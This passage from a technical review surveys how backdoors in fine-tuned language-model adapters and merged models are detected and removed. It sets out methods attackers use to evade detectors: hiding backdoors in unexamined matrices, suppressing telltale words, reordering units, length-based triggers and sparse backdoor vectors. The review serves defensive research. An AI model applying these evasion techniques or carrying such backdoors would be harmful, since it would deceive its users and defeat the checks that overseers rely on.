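Sun and colleagues conclude that evading the detector considerably weakens the backdoor. This is true on average, but the effect varied widely between adapters. With many strong steps, the backdoor's success rate averaged 45.5%, with a standard deviation of 48 percentage points. That is close to the largest possible for this average, so the backdoor must have kept nearly all its strength in some adapters and lost it in others. All of these adapters got past the detector, so an attacker could publish one whose backdoor still works, with almost no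 loss of ordinary accuracy.

These attacks also start with a finished adapter. An attacker could instead train the backdoor and the disguise together, which might preserve more of both. Neither Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues nor Pitzalis and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker trying to evade it.

Some attackers may evade a detector without designing their attack to fool it. PEFTGuard labelled every adapter in a test by Chen, Sun and colleagues as clean, including all the poisoned ones. They attribute the missed detections partly to blending, which mixes clean and malicious changes in the same weights. But PEFTGuard did much the same with some unfamiliar attacks in its developers' own experiments. The backdoors may still have left a trace in the weights, but one too different from the training examples for PEFTGuard to detect.

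A simpler way to evade a detector is to put the backdoor in matrices it doesn't examine. PADBench supplies only attention corrections, and Z-PEFT examines only the query and value matrices. If an attacker adds a feed-forward backdoor, as in *LoRATK*, to an adapter that modifies only the query and value matrices, the original corrections can stay unchanged, so a detector that examines only those has no evidence of the backdoor. Extending the detector to the feed-forward matrices would close this gap but would require new training examples.

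Detection also depends on which layer of the model the adapter modifies. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues moved their adapters to different layers, a combined measure of how easily they could separate clean adapters from backdoored ones fell from 0.79 in the 21st layer to 0.07 in the ninth, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### When backdoored adapters are rare

Tests of these detectors usually contain equal numbers of clean and backdoored adapters. Backdoored adapters are probably much rarer on a public platform, so a larger share of alarms there would be false. Nobody has measured the true rate, but suppose that 1 adapter in 10,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 99% of backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Only about 1 in 100 flagged adapters would then have a backdoor.

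| | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters on the platform | 10 | 99,990 |
| Adapters flagged | about 10 | about 1,000 |

The detector classifies about 99% of all adapters correctly, but only about 1% of those it flags have a backdoor. A platform that deleted every flagged adapter would remove about 100 clean ones for each backdoored one.

At the same assumed rate of backdoored adapters, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01% before half of the flagged adapters were backdoored. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 clean test adapters with no false alarms, more than twice as many adapters as PADBench contains. Tests with 50 clean adapters cannot distinguish a false alarm rate of 0.01% from one of 1%, which on this platform would mean 10 and 1,000 false alarms respectively.

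A weight-based detector could still cut the number of adapters needing closer inspection from 100,000 to about 1,000. The platform could then apply slower methods to those, including methods meant to identify the trigger or the payload. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, keeping only the adapters flagged by both would leave about 10 backdoored adapters and 10 clean ones. In practice the mistakes may be related, because unusual training could give an adapter both unusual weights and unusual behaviour.

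Lelle combined a weight-based test with a behavioural one in the opposite way, flagging an adapter if either test was positive. On Qwen 1.5B, this caught six backdoored adapters that the behavioural test could miss when its phrases were unrelated to the trigger. On the example platform, however, the same rule would roughly double the false alarms to 2,000 and catch almost no additional backdoored adapters, since a single test already catches nearly all 10.

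## Recovering the trigger or the hidden behaviour

A platform that flags 1,000 adapters to catch ten backdoored ones still has to work out which ten they are. A likely trigger gives the reviewer something specific to test, which the label "backdoored" alone does not. The reviewer can add the trigger phrase to a few dozen ordinary prompts, compare the answers with and without it, and probably dismiss the alarm if nothing changes.

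Knowing the payload helps a reviewer distinguish a planted behaviour from a requested one. For example, a company might pay a supplier to fine-tune a coding model so that the programs it writes use the company's new web address. The finished model replaces one address with another, which an attacker might also want. To tell whether the change was requested or planted, the reviewer has to compare a description of it with what the company asked for.

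Recovering either the trigger or the payload helps an operator, even without the other. An operator who knows the trigger can block it and search old logs for it. If the operator knows only the payload, they can still guard against it, for example by limiting which addresses generated programs may contact.

### Making a model repeat its poisoned examples

Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger by running the suspect model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored language models tend to memorise poisoned training examples better than clean ones. This may be because the poisoned examples repeat the same trigger and often the same answer.

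The scanner uses the model's memorisation of poisoned training examples to narrow the search for the trigger. It prompts the model with only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then generates a message and an answer, which in a backdoored model often reproduce a poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings, looks for strings that recur in the outputs, and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

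It then ranks the candidates by three effects that triggers tend to have inside a backdoored model. The first concerns attention. The tokens of a trigger attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. The trigger also makes the model's next words more predictable, and it makes the model's normal answer less likely. The scanner combines these effects into one score for each candidate x:

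score(x) = γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·P(x)

A is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, H is the uncertainty about the next words, P is the log-probability of the model's normal answer, and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A low score makes a candidate suspicious. Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates to 24 simple questions and checks whether the answers become much more alike.

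The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and none of 13 clean models. The 36 included all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, nine of which the researchers had made with LoRA or a memory-saving variant of it. In the five models it missed, the trigger either did not stand out in the leaked text or did not reach the top ten candidates. With only 13 clean models tested, the false alarm rate could be as high as 21% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

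For a second payload, insecure code, the scanner detected the backdoor in five of six models. One recovered phrase looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. An approximate trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time, and Lelle's adapters similarly responded to related phrases.

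The scanner's final check depends on the kind of payload, so Bullwinkel and colleagues are only partly right that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the payload. To detect the fixed payload, the check measures similarity between answers, and to detect the insecure code, it uses a program that finds security flaws. A reviewer therefore has to decide what kinds of payload to check for. The scanner also works mainly on fixed triggers. Microsoft adds that it may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints, which are secret responses used to prove who made a model.

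Two later studies suggest that triggers leak less reliably than payloads. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) sampled 39 outputs from a model backdoored with LoRA and found the payload in 31 and the trigger in none. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) sampled 2,000 outputs from each of several backdoored models and ranked 72,558 vocabulary entries by how much more often they appeared there than in the base model's outputs. No trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th. Neither study reproduced the whole scanner, so they cast doubt on its leakage step more than on the 36 detections.

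### Watching the directions that fine-tuning changed

Other methods start from the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's. For one matrix, this difference, ΔW, splits into singular directions just as a LoRA correction does. Each input direction v is paired with an output direction u, and fine-tuning makes the matrix add u to its output when v appears in the input. If a backdoor accounts for much of the change, one of the strongest directions should come from it.

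*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) used these directions to monitor a deployed model. Each layer has two matrices that write to the model's running representation of the text, one in attention and one in the feed-forward part. The monitor takes the 20 strongest output directions u of each matrix and records how closely the model's activations line up with each direction on ordinary inputs. It flags a new input if any of these values falls outside the range seen so far.

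In nine experiments with backdoors that unlock harmful answers, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered inputs, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones. The backdoored models included LoRA models with five types of trigger. The monitor's main advantage over methods that study activations alone is that it does not need a supply of triggered inputs. In one poisoned model, a standard statistical analysis of activations separated triggered prompts from the rest when it had 313 of them, but failed with ten. A single direction taken from the weights separated the two groups cleanly.

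The monitor must process many ordinary inputs before false alarms become rare. Zhong and Raghunathan show that the false alarm rate with t directions is at most about 2t/n, because a new harmless input has about a 2/n chance of being the highest or lowest of n inputs on any one direction. For a 32-layer model, which has 1,280 monitored directions, this limit falls to 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The monitor also widens the normal range after each alarm, so the same trigger could pass a second time unless the operator excludes flagged inputs from the range.

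This method gives the reviewer a suspicious input to examine for a trigger, but only after somebody has used the trigger. Before release, the reviewer has to interpret the directions instead.

### Turning a direction into words

A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final internal state with a vector for every token in the vocabulary. The same comparison can be applied to a direction u:

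score of token k = e_k · u

where e_k is the vector for token k. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8), the vector for "whale" is (3, 4) and the vector for "table" is (4, −3). The scores are 5 and 0, so a change along u makes the model more likely to write "whale" and has no effect on "table". Real vectors have thousands of entries, and the sign of u is arbitrary, so a reviewer has to look at both ends of the ranking.

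This shortcut, called the logit lens, ignores how later layers rotate a direction from the middle of the model and mix it with other information. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore tried two newer lenses, which first multiply u by a matrix that estimates the average effect of the later layers. The better one, the J++-lens, estimates that matrix separately for different kinds of activation and gives less weight to the noisy estimates.

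They made five kinds of backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B and trained one of them both with LoRA and by full fine-tuning. They also trained a second version of each, penalising the model for giving telltale words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. The table shows the best rank, out of 72,558, of a word describing the payload when they combined the rankings from most of the model's layers.

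| Payload and trigger | Logit lens | J++-lens | J++-lens, telltale words suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hostile reply, secret string | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Mentions of whales, secret string | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, rare word, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Harmful compliance, rare word, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Mentions of whales, any question about classical music | 62 | 4 | 3 |
| Hostility to a public figure, any question about that person | 31 | 20 | 1 |

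With the J++-lens, a payload word was among the first ten entries in 11 of the 12 cases, but the researchers knew which words to look for. On the list for the whale backdoor with a secret string, "whale" came first, followed by fragments and common words such as "the", "for" and "who". A reviewer without that knowledge would probably notice "whale", but "cannot" or "illegal" on a list for the harmful-compliance backdoor would be much less revealing.

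Petrowitsch and colleagues tested for this problem with control models trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For most payloads, the telltale words ranked low in the control. For harmful compliance with LoRA, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the list showed only that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses. The controls also leave out harmless models fine-tuned on a payload's topic. A model fine-tuned to discuss whales, for example, would probably produce the same list as the whale backdoor.

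### Reading the trigger from the weights

Learning the trigger should change different matrices from learning the payload. It should change those that take the running representation as input, such as each layer's query, key and value matrices and first feed-forward matrices. If fine-tuning taught the model to detect one word, these matrices should respond to that word differently than they did before.

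Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured this response for every token without running the suspect model. For token k, the method takes the vector x_k that the base model would feed into a layer, multiplies it by the change in a reading matrix, and measures the length of the result, ‖ΔW·x_k‖. This number alone is nearly useless, because fine-tuned versions of a base model tend to change their responses to the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

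Khilar therefore compares each token's score with the same token's scores in clean fine-tuned models:

z = (score − clean average) / clean standard deviation

Suppose a common word scores 9, against a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, which gives it a z of 0.5. A trigger word that scores 3, against a clean average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, has a z of 8. The method scans the early layers and reports the word with the highest z. On three backdoors where Khilar tried both versions, the method named the trigger every time with this adjustment and never without it.

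In the main test, the method's top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 backdoored models, which were built on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. When triggered, the models were meant to agree with a wrong answer the user had suggested. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, so the method could not succeed merely by detecting an unusual opening. Khilar fixed the method before inventing the triggers for this test, which makes the result more convincing than if the method had been tuned on them.

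Khilar tested only a narrow range of models, though. All were full fine-tunes rather than LoRA, had at most half a billion weights, and learned one artificial task, with the trigger in an eighth of the training prompts. The method also finds a trace of the trigger rather than the backdoor itself. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the method identified the trigger correctly even though later training had already destroyed the backdoor.

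Petrowitsch and colleagues searched for triggers in a similar way but used the strongest input directions v for comparison instead of clean models. A trigger word ranked first or second for the backdoors involving harmful compliance, the classical-music topic and the public figure. For the two secret strings that triggered a fixed reply or talk of whales, the best trigger word ranked only 811th and 112th, respectively, while words from the payload ranked first. Triggers that ranked high in the backdoored models also ranked high in the controls, which were trained on the same phrases but had no backdoor. A reviewer still has to test each candidate on the model.

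### Asking a language model to review the change

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested a method that compares how fine-tuning changed a model's weights with what the customer ordered. A program projects the weight difference onto the vocabulary and prints the most affected tokens on one page. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reads this page, six example tasks and a few sentences describing what the fine-tuning should change, and decides whether the fine-tuned model does anything else that affects security.

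The models were versions of Gemma 3 270M that write code for web requests. The main backdoor changed the ending of the address in each request. On a typical page for a backdoored model, one row showed that fine-tuning had raised the score of the replacement ending at the point where the model was about to write the normal one. None of the 22 clean comparison models had that change.

GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). When the brief allowed the new address, it flagged one of the 47, and when Bulut removed the rows that showed the change, it flagged none. The verdict therefore depended on both the evidence and the brief. None of the trained classifiers in the previous section takes the brief into account.

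If 10 of 100,000 models were backdoored, a 2.2% false alarm rate would still produce about 2,200 false alarms. But each alarm comes with a specific claim, and most false alarms involved an unrelated word in a path or address, which a person could often check quickly.

The method was much weaker on payloads that Bulut had not designed the page for. GPT-6 Astra flagged 11 of 16 models that used a look-alike address, 6 of 15 that sent an extra request, and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. Another AI model proposed two further kinds of harmful change, and GPT-6 Astra caught 2 of 16 models that had them. A short program applying fixed rules to the same page caught 40 of the 47 main backdoors, as many as GPT-6 Astra, but raised 26 false alarms on the 320 clean models.

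The method found none of the 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters. These adapters changed only attention matrices, so the most useful part of each page, which describes the last feed-forward block, was empty. The payload's word appeared in other parts of only seven of the 48 pages.

### Comparing what the two models would write

A reviewer can also compare the models' outputs by giving the base model and the fine-tuned model the same ordinary text and listing the words that fine-tuning made more likely at each point. This can expose a payload even when the trigger is absent and the model never writes the payload. The model with the whale backdoor triggered by a secret string never mentioned whales in its answers to clean prompts, but Diff Mining, a method of this kind, ranked "whale" first because the word had become slightly more likely throughout.

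Bulut gave GPT-6 Astra a page made this way from the six example tasks, which took only 12 runs through the models. GPT-6 Astra detected 46 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes. It also detected 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged one of the 48 clean ones. For LoRA, this simple comparison worked far better than reading the weights.

An attacker can remove the trace, however. In the versions trained to suppress telltale words, Diff Mining's rank for the hostile reply fell from second to 789th, and for the whale backdoor with a secret string from first to below 8,000th. The weight-based rankings barely worsened. Bulut's backdoors were not trained to suppress such words, so the success on adapters may not hold against an attacker who expects the comparison.

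### When every model looks suspicious

Tanveer built a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence. It compares the model's weights with those of the base model when one is available, tries rare tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual activations, and checks the output for requests to run programs or download files. It does not carry out these requests. In two backdoored models, the scanner gave the reviewer both a trigger and a payload by finding tokens that made the model ask to open a calculator or a text editor.

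In a test on 22 models, the scanner labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so that label didn't help in choosing which models to inspect. The "backdoored" label was always correct, but Tanveer had adjusted the scanner's rules using some of the same models, so it could be less accurate on new ones.

Weight anomalies alone are weak evidence of a backdoor, because harmless fine-tuning can also produce them. Tanveer measured how far the most-changed row of any matrix stood out from the others, in standard deviations. The weight test flagged a backdoored LoRA model (14.6), a harmless model trained with the same LoRA settings (14.1), and a third model with a backdoor written directly into a few matrices (20.4).

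Comparing a model's weights with those of its base model can reveal tampering that tests with ordinary prompts miss. Tanveer planted a backdoor in one version of Phi-2 by changing about 0.0002% of the weights. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on all eight ordinary prompts, but the most-changed row of weights stood out by 226 standard deviations. From this comparison, a reviewer could tell where to look but not what the change does.

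### What each method needs

None of these methods requires the reviewer to supply poisoned examples, which is an advantage over trained classifiers. However, Bulut and Tanveer used backdoored models while designing theirs. The methods' other requirements differ considerably.

| Method | Base model | Clean fine-tuned models | Other requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Not needed | None | A check for each kind of payload | Likely trigger and its effect |
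| Zhong and Raghunathan | Needed | None | Ordinary traffic, and a use of the trigger | Suspicious inputs |
| Khilar | Needed | About six | None | One likely trigger word |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Needed | None | A lens fitted to the base model | Lists of words linked to the payload or trigger |
| Bulut, from weights | Needed | 52 in the experiment | A brief and example tasks | Description of the payload |
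| Tanveer | Optional | None | A list of suspicious actions | Trigger tokens and requested actions |

The base model for a shared LoRA adapter is usually public, and the adapter itself contains the weight difference. Clean adapters for comparison are harder to get because someone has to train them for each base model. Khilar and Bulut can examine a suspect model without running it, but this matters less when the file contains only numbers and the reviewer runs the model isolated from other systems.

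### Triggers with no fixed wording

Microsoft's scanner has difficulty with topic triggers because poisoned questions on a topic, such as classical music, need not share any string. Lists of trigger candidates made from the model's weights work better. For the classical-music backdoor, the first ten candidates included five composers' names, "concerto" and "sonata", from which a reviewer could guess the topic. The control model had learned the topic too, so the reviewer would still need to ask the suspect model about music and compare its answers with the base model's.

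A trigger does not have to involve the content of the text. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. A language model has to keep track of word positions to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so it can also learn to behave differently once the input passes a certain length. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant such a backdoor. One backdoor made the model reveal the hidden instructions its operator had given it. In another experiment, an ordinary conversation activated the backdoor once it grew long enough, without anyone trying to trigger it.

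Methods that rank words cannot identify a trigger based on conversation length. The payload might still appear in leaked text or in a list made from the weights, but none of the detection studies above includes a length trigger. A reviewer who suspects one could run the same requests in short and long conversations. This should expose a backdoor that works above a certain length, but could easily miss one that works only at an exact length.

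Wen and colleagues also made backdoors that need both a phrase and a certain input length. Microsoft's scanner does its final check by trying candidate phrases on short, simple questions, so it could reject the right phrase because a backdoor that also needs a long input would stay inactive.

### Backdoors built to avoid detection

Khilar tested attackers who knew how the method worked. Keeping the first few layers unchanged during poisoning had little effect, and the method still identified the trigger in 12 of 14 models. It failed in all 16 models where the attacker kept more layers unchanged and then disguised them with harmless-looking changes. It also failed in all eight models where the attacker penalised the method's score during training, at every penalty strength tried, and the backdoor still worked in all of them. In these eight models, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in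 the scanned matrices, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would cause.

Petrowitsch and colleagues found two ways to hide the whale backdoor from methods that examine the writing matrices. Reordering and rescaling a model's internal units, without changing what it computes, moved the highest-ranked whale word from first to 101st with the J++-lens. Training only the reading matrices moved it to 261st. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first in both cases, so the researchers recommend using both kinds of method.

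An attacker could probably defeat that combination too. Reordering the units doesn't change the model's outputs, so an attacker could suppress the telltale words first and then reorder the units. The study did not test this. The reordering would be conspicuous, though, because it changes the weights far more than ordinary fine-tuning does, and a reviewer might be able to undo it by matching the units to those of the base model. A low-rank adapter cannot reorder thousands of units this way.

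Training only the reading matrices is a bigger concern for adapters, because many harmless ones already do it. The common layout modifies only the query and value matrices and leaves both writing matrices unchanged, so the payload readout of Petrowitsch and colleagues and the monitor of Zhong and Raghunathan would have no difference to analyse. Khilar's method examines query and value matrices, but its performance on adapters is unknown.

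### A merged model without its parts

None of these studies tests a merged model whose original parts are unavailable. A reviewer who knows the base model can subtract it to get the weighted sum of all the task vectors, but the backdoor may be a small part of that sum. For example, if the backdoor is the strongest direction in the attacker's checkpoint, with a singular value of 8, averaging four models reduces that value to 2. If the other three models contribute ten directions with values of about 3, a method that keeps only the four strongest directions will probably miss the backdoor.

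The closest evidence concerns the share of poisoned training examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues poisoned 20% to 50% of the examples for their models, and they warn that at lower shares the backdoor's directions could fall below the legitimate ones. Bulut's detection rate fell from 15 of 16 with 22% of the examples poisoned to 11 of 16 with 4%. Merging shrinks a backdoor differently, so these figures indicate the likely direction of merging's effect but not its size.

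Microsoft's scanner is the easiest to apply to an unknown merge because it does not need the base model or the separate parts. But it requires the merged model to retain memorised poisoned examples. Merging could weaken this memorisation while leaving the backdoor active, or the reverse.

Merging-conditional backdoors pose the opposite problem, because the reviewer has the part but the backdoor does not work yet. Microsoft's scanner would reject even the correct trigger, since adding it changes nothing. Methods that recover the trigger from the weights might do better, because the attacker still has to train the model to recognise it. In the control models, one such method ranked the trigger high although no backdoor existed. This causes false alarms in ordinary use, but here a reviewer could merge the part with a few clean models and then try the phrase the method found.

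## Merging as a defence, and defences applied while merging

A user who suspects that a model has a backdoor but cannot find it may still be able to weaken it by merging the model with others. Some researchers recommend this because merging dilutes ordinary backdoors. Their argument has three premises: the other models do not share the backdoor, averaging shrinks whatever the models do not share, and a backdoor stops working once it is small enough. If all three hold, the user needs only a few compatible models, without the trigger or the training data.

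### Averaging a backdoor away

Arora, He and colleagues (2024) first proposed this defence in *Here's a Free Lunch*. Most of their experiments used BERT, an older model, to classify text. They poisoned 20% of the training examples for a film-review classifier, using five kinds of trigger in turn, then averaged the resulting models with one another or with clean ones. The table gives the attack success rates.

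| Trigger | Poisoned model alone | Averaged with one clean model | Five poisoned models averaged | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Grammatical structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of the target label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 41.4% |

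The last column gives the lowest rate a defence could reasonably reach, because some triggers change a review so much that even a clean model often assigns the attacker's label. Averaging with one clean model lowered the attack's success rate by 23 to 65 percentage points. Averaging the five poisoned models lowered it by 33 to 96 points, and accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%.

Merging five poisoned models produces a safer model than merging one poisoned model with one clean one. The merging coefficient probably explains most of the difference, since each model has a coefficient of one half in the merge of two and one fifth in the merge of five. When Arora and colleagues averaged each poisoned model with three clean ones trained on other review datasets, the attack success rates were between 5% and 43%, similar to those for the five poisoned models. The number of other models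 therefore seems to matter more than whether they are clean, provided that the backdoors have different triggers. They can share a target label, as all five did here.

Arora and colleagues also tested generative language models, merging each with one clean model. One backdoor made a model write a fixed string, and merging reduced its success rate from 98.5% to 2%. Another made a model judge texts too positively, and its success rate fell from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for a clean model. A third made a model mention a restaurant chain, but it worked only 3.4% of the time before merging, so its fall to 0.2% is weak evidence that merging helps. Merging only partly restored the first model's ordinary abilities. On one word-prediction benchmark, the clean model scored 61.8%, the backdoored one 50.0% and the merged one 55.5%.

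### Repairing a model that grades other models

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of another. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) put backdoors in two judges built on Mistral-7B. One scores an answer from 1 to 5, and the other picks the better of two. The attacker submits a model for judging that includes the trigger in all its answers, and the poisoned judges favour that model.

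Tong and colleagues averaged the two judges with equal weights. Developers already merge these two kinds of judge to get one model that does both jobs, so the defence adds no extra step. The same rare word triggered the backdoor in both judges, which makes this a harder test than merging models with different triggers.

The backdoor in the marking judge disappeared after merging. The share of the attacker's model's answers that received the top mark fell from 93.8% to zero, and their average mark fell from 4.9 to 1.6, close to the 1.5 that a clean judge gave. The judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini, the reference model, rose from 45% to 54%.

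The comparing judge improved much less. It preferred the attacker's answers 95% of the time before merging and 58.8% afterwards, while a clean judge preferred them 22.5% of the time. When Tong and colleagues simulated a weaker attacker who could not change the training labels, merging raised the rate from 31% to 46%. Their claim that merging reduces the attack to nearly 0% is therefore true only of the marking judge. Both backdoors had a coefficient of one half, so dilution alone does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that a comparison has only two outcomes, so even a weakened backdoor may be enough to change the result. Each test used only 80 prompts, but the gap between 0% and 58.8% is too large to be due to chance.

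### Where the argument fails

The first premise fails when every model in the merge has the same weakness. Averaging scales down the task vectors but not the base model's weights, so it cannot dilute a backdoor already in the base. BadMerging is a milder case, because its trigger exploits a weakness that every model in the merge inherits from the base. Pawlak and colleagues cite such triggers as a reason to doubt that merging defends against backdoors without extra measures.

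The second premise is true of simple averaging but not of every merging method. With Task Arithmetic's usual fixed coefficient, adding clean models does not dilute the backdoor further. With TIES, a large change to a weight that appears only in the attacker's model can enter the average undiluted. Arora and colleagues found TIES about as good a defence as averaging when all the models were trained on the same dataset, but worse when the clean models were trained on other datasets.

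Results on CLIP image classifiers show the same pattern. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, merged six models for different tasks, two of which had backdoors. On those two tasks, the average attack success rate was 99% before merging, 93% after simple averaging and 99% after TIES.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the backdoor's initial strength and on what the other models contribute. In the film-review experiments, which used a coefficient of one half, the fixed-sentence trigger still worked 99% of the time after averaging with a clean model trained on IMDB reviews, but only 24% of the time with one trained on Amazon reviews. Training the poisoned model for longer than the clean one also weakened the defence. The attack succeeded 67% of the time after nine passes through the data for the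 poisoned model and three for the clean one.

These attackers had not prepared for merging, but BadMerging, LoBAM and Merge Hijacking are designed to withstand the dilution it causes. A user therefore cannot assume that merging will weaken an unknown backdoor. SMOKE's backdoor stays inactive until the model is merged, so using merging as a defence would activate it.

### Merging in a conflict model

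Merging is meant to combine what different models have learned, which can include a backdoor. In *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) showed this by merging a language model trained on clean examples of emotion classification with one trained on backdoor examples. The merged model classified 92% of clean texts correctly and gave the attacker's label to 83% of triggered ones. This is an extreme case, because an attacker would normally publish a model that also has a useful skill.

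Their remedy is for the defender to train a model specifically for the merge. The defender fine-tunes the pretrained model with LoRA on clean examples of the suspect model's own task. About a tenth as many examples as in the original training set are enough. The defender then merges this conflict model with the suspect one:

θ_merged = t · θ_conflict + (1 − t) · θ_suspect

where t sets the conflict model's share. The idea is that the conflict model contradicts the backdoor because it has learned the correct answers for the same kind of input. A second part of the defence works on the prompt. GPT-3.5 writes background information that contradicts the suspect model's answer, and the defender adds it to the user's text.

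The table gives results for emotion classification against a backdoor whose trigger has several parts.

| Model | Success rate before | Prompt evidence only | Merge only | Both | Accuracy before | Accuracy after merge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 74.9% | 61.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 94.6% | 94.1% |
| GPT-J | 98.9% | 86.6% | 13.0% | 11.2% | 93.3% | 90.7% |
| LLaMA | 99.7% | 84.9% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% |
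| LLaMA-2 | 100% | 97.1% | 12.5% | 11.3% | 91.3% | 88.8% |

The merge accounted for nearly all of the reduction in attack success. In a conversational test, where the attacker had spread the trigger over several turns of a chat, the merge alone also reduced the success rate from 38–71% to 5–11%. This is better evidence for chatbots than the classification results, although the models tested are now old.

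After ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, the emotion backdoor still worked 100% of the time in LLaMA and LLaMA-2. Merging has an advantage over fine-tuning because it scales down all of the suspect model's changes, including those that produce the response to the trigger.

It is less clear that a conflict model works better than any other clean model for the same task. In the merge that kept 83% of the backdoor, the clean model appears to have differed from a conflict model mainly in having more training data. The suspect models differed more, because one had learned only the backdoor and the other had also learned the task, which could explain why only one merge succeeded.

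Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who anticipates the defence by training a conflict model and subtracting it from the poisoned model before publishing. This attack succeeded 71% to 100% of the time before the defence was applied and 9% to 15% afterwards. They did not test an attacker who amplifies the backdoor, as Merge Hijacking does, although that is the more obvious way to counter dilution.

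### Leaving suspicious weights out of the merge

Instead of shrinking every change equally, a defender can try to leave out the ones that carry the backdoor. Yang and colleagues do this for image classifiers with Defence-Aware Merging (DAM), which learns two masks. A mask is a list of numbers, one for each weight, by which the method multiplies the task vectors. Where the mask is zero, the merged model keeps the base model's weight. The first mask, M₁, reduces interference between tasks, and the second, M₂, is meant to remove backdoors. DAM chooses them by minimising

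Σᵢ [ L(M₁ ⊙ τ; Dᵢ) + w · L(M₁ ⊙ M₂ ⊙ τ; Dᵢ + Δᵢ) ]

Here τ stands for all the task vectors, ⊙ is entrywise multiplication, Dᵢ is a set of images for task i, and w is the weight given to safety. DAM adds the perturbation Δᵢ to the images as a substitute for the unknown trigger. It alternates between updating the masks and updating both the perturbation and the merging coefficients.

The defender needs images for each task but not their labels, the trigger, or any knowledge of which models have backdoors. Because it has no labels, DAM uses entropy as the loss L, which is low when the model is confident. This is a weakness because a backdoored model can be very confident in the attacker's label, so low entropy on the perturbed images does not mean that the model classifies them correctly.

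The improvements were modest. The table compares DAM with Concrete AM, the most accurate ordinary merging method in the study, on merges of six CLIP models.

| Poisoned models | Method | Success rate on attacked tasks | Accuracy on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Concrete AM | 70.8% | 85.9% |
| Two | DAM | 64.5% | 85.2% |
| Four | Concrete AM | 44.5% | 86.6% |
| Four | DAM | 34.0% | 85.9% |

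With two poisoned models, the average combines very different results on the two attacked tasks. On one set of aerial photographs, DAM reduced the success rate from 46% to 43%, which left almost nothing to remove, since even a clean model gave the attacker's label 42% of the time. On the other task, which used satellite images, the backdoor was still highly effective after the rate fell from 96% to 86%, compared with 24% for a clean model.

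Fisher merging, an older method that weights each parameter by its estimated importance, had a lower attack success rate than DAM on the same two tasks (59.6%), but its accuracy over all six tasks was only 76.3%. DAM loses less than one point of accuracy, but it gave little protection against backdoors in this test.

Yang and colleagues also added BadMerging to models merged with DAM. The average success rate over all six tasks rose from 35.8% to 36.4% with two poisoned models and from 36.1% to 37.1% with four. BadMerging therefore did little additional harm, but even without it the averages were well above the 24.8% for clean models.

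### Subtracting a backdoor the defender knows

Pawlak and colleagues used their backdoor vector β, the difference between a backdoored model and a clean one, for an attack and a defence. They tested both on CLIP image classifiers.

The attack is the one that raised BadMerging's success rate from 27% to 97% in merges of ten CIFAR100 models. It combines several backdoor vectors into a sparse one:

β_sparse = m ⊙ (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_k)

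where the mask m is 1 for weights that all k vectors change in the same direction and 0 for the rest. The attacker can make the vectors by subtracting several clean models from one backdoored model. Differences that appear whichever clean model the attacker subtracts are more likely to belong to the backdoor than to random variation in training.

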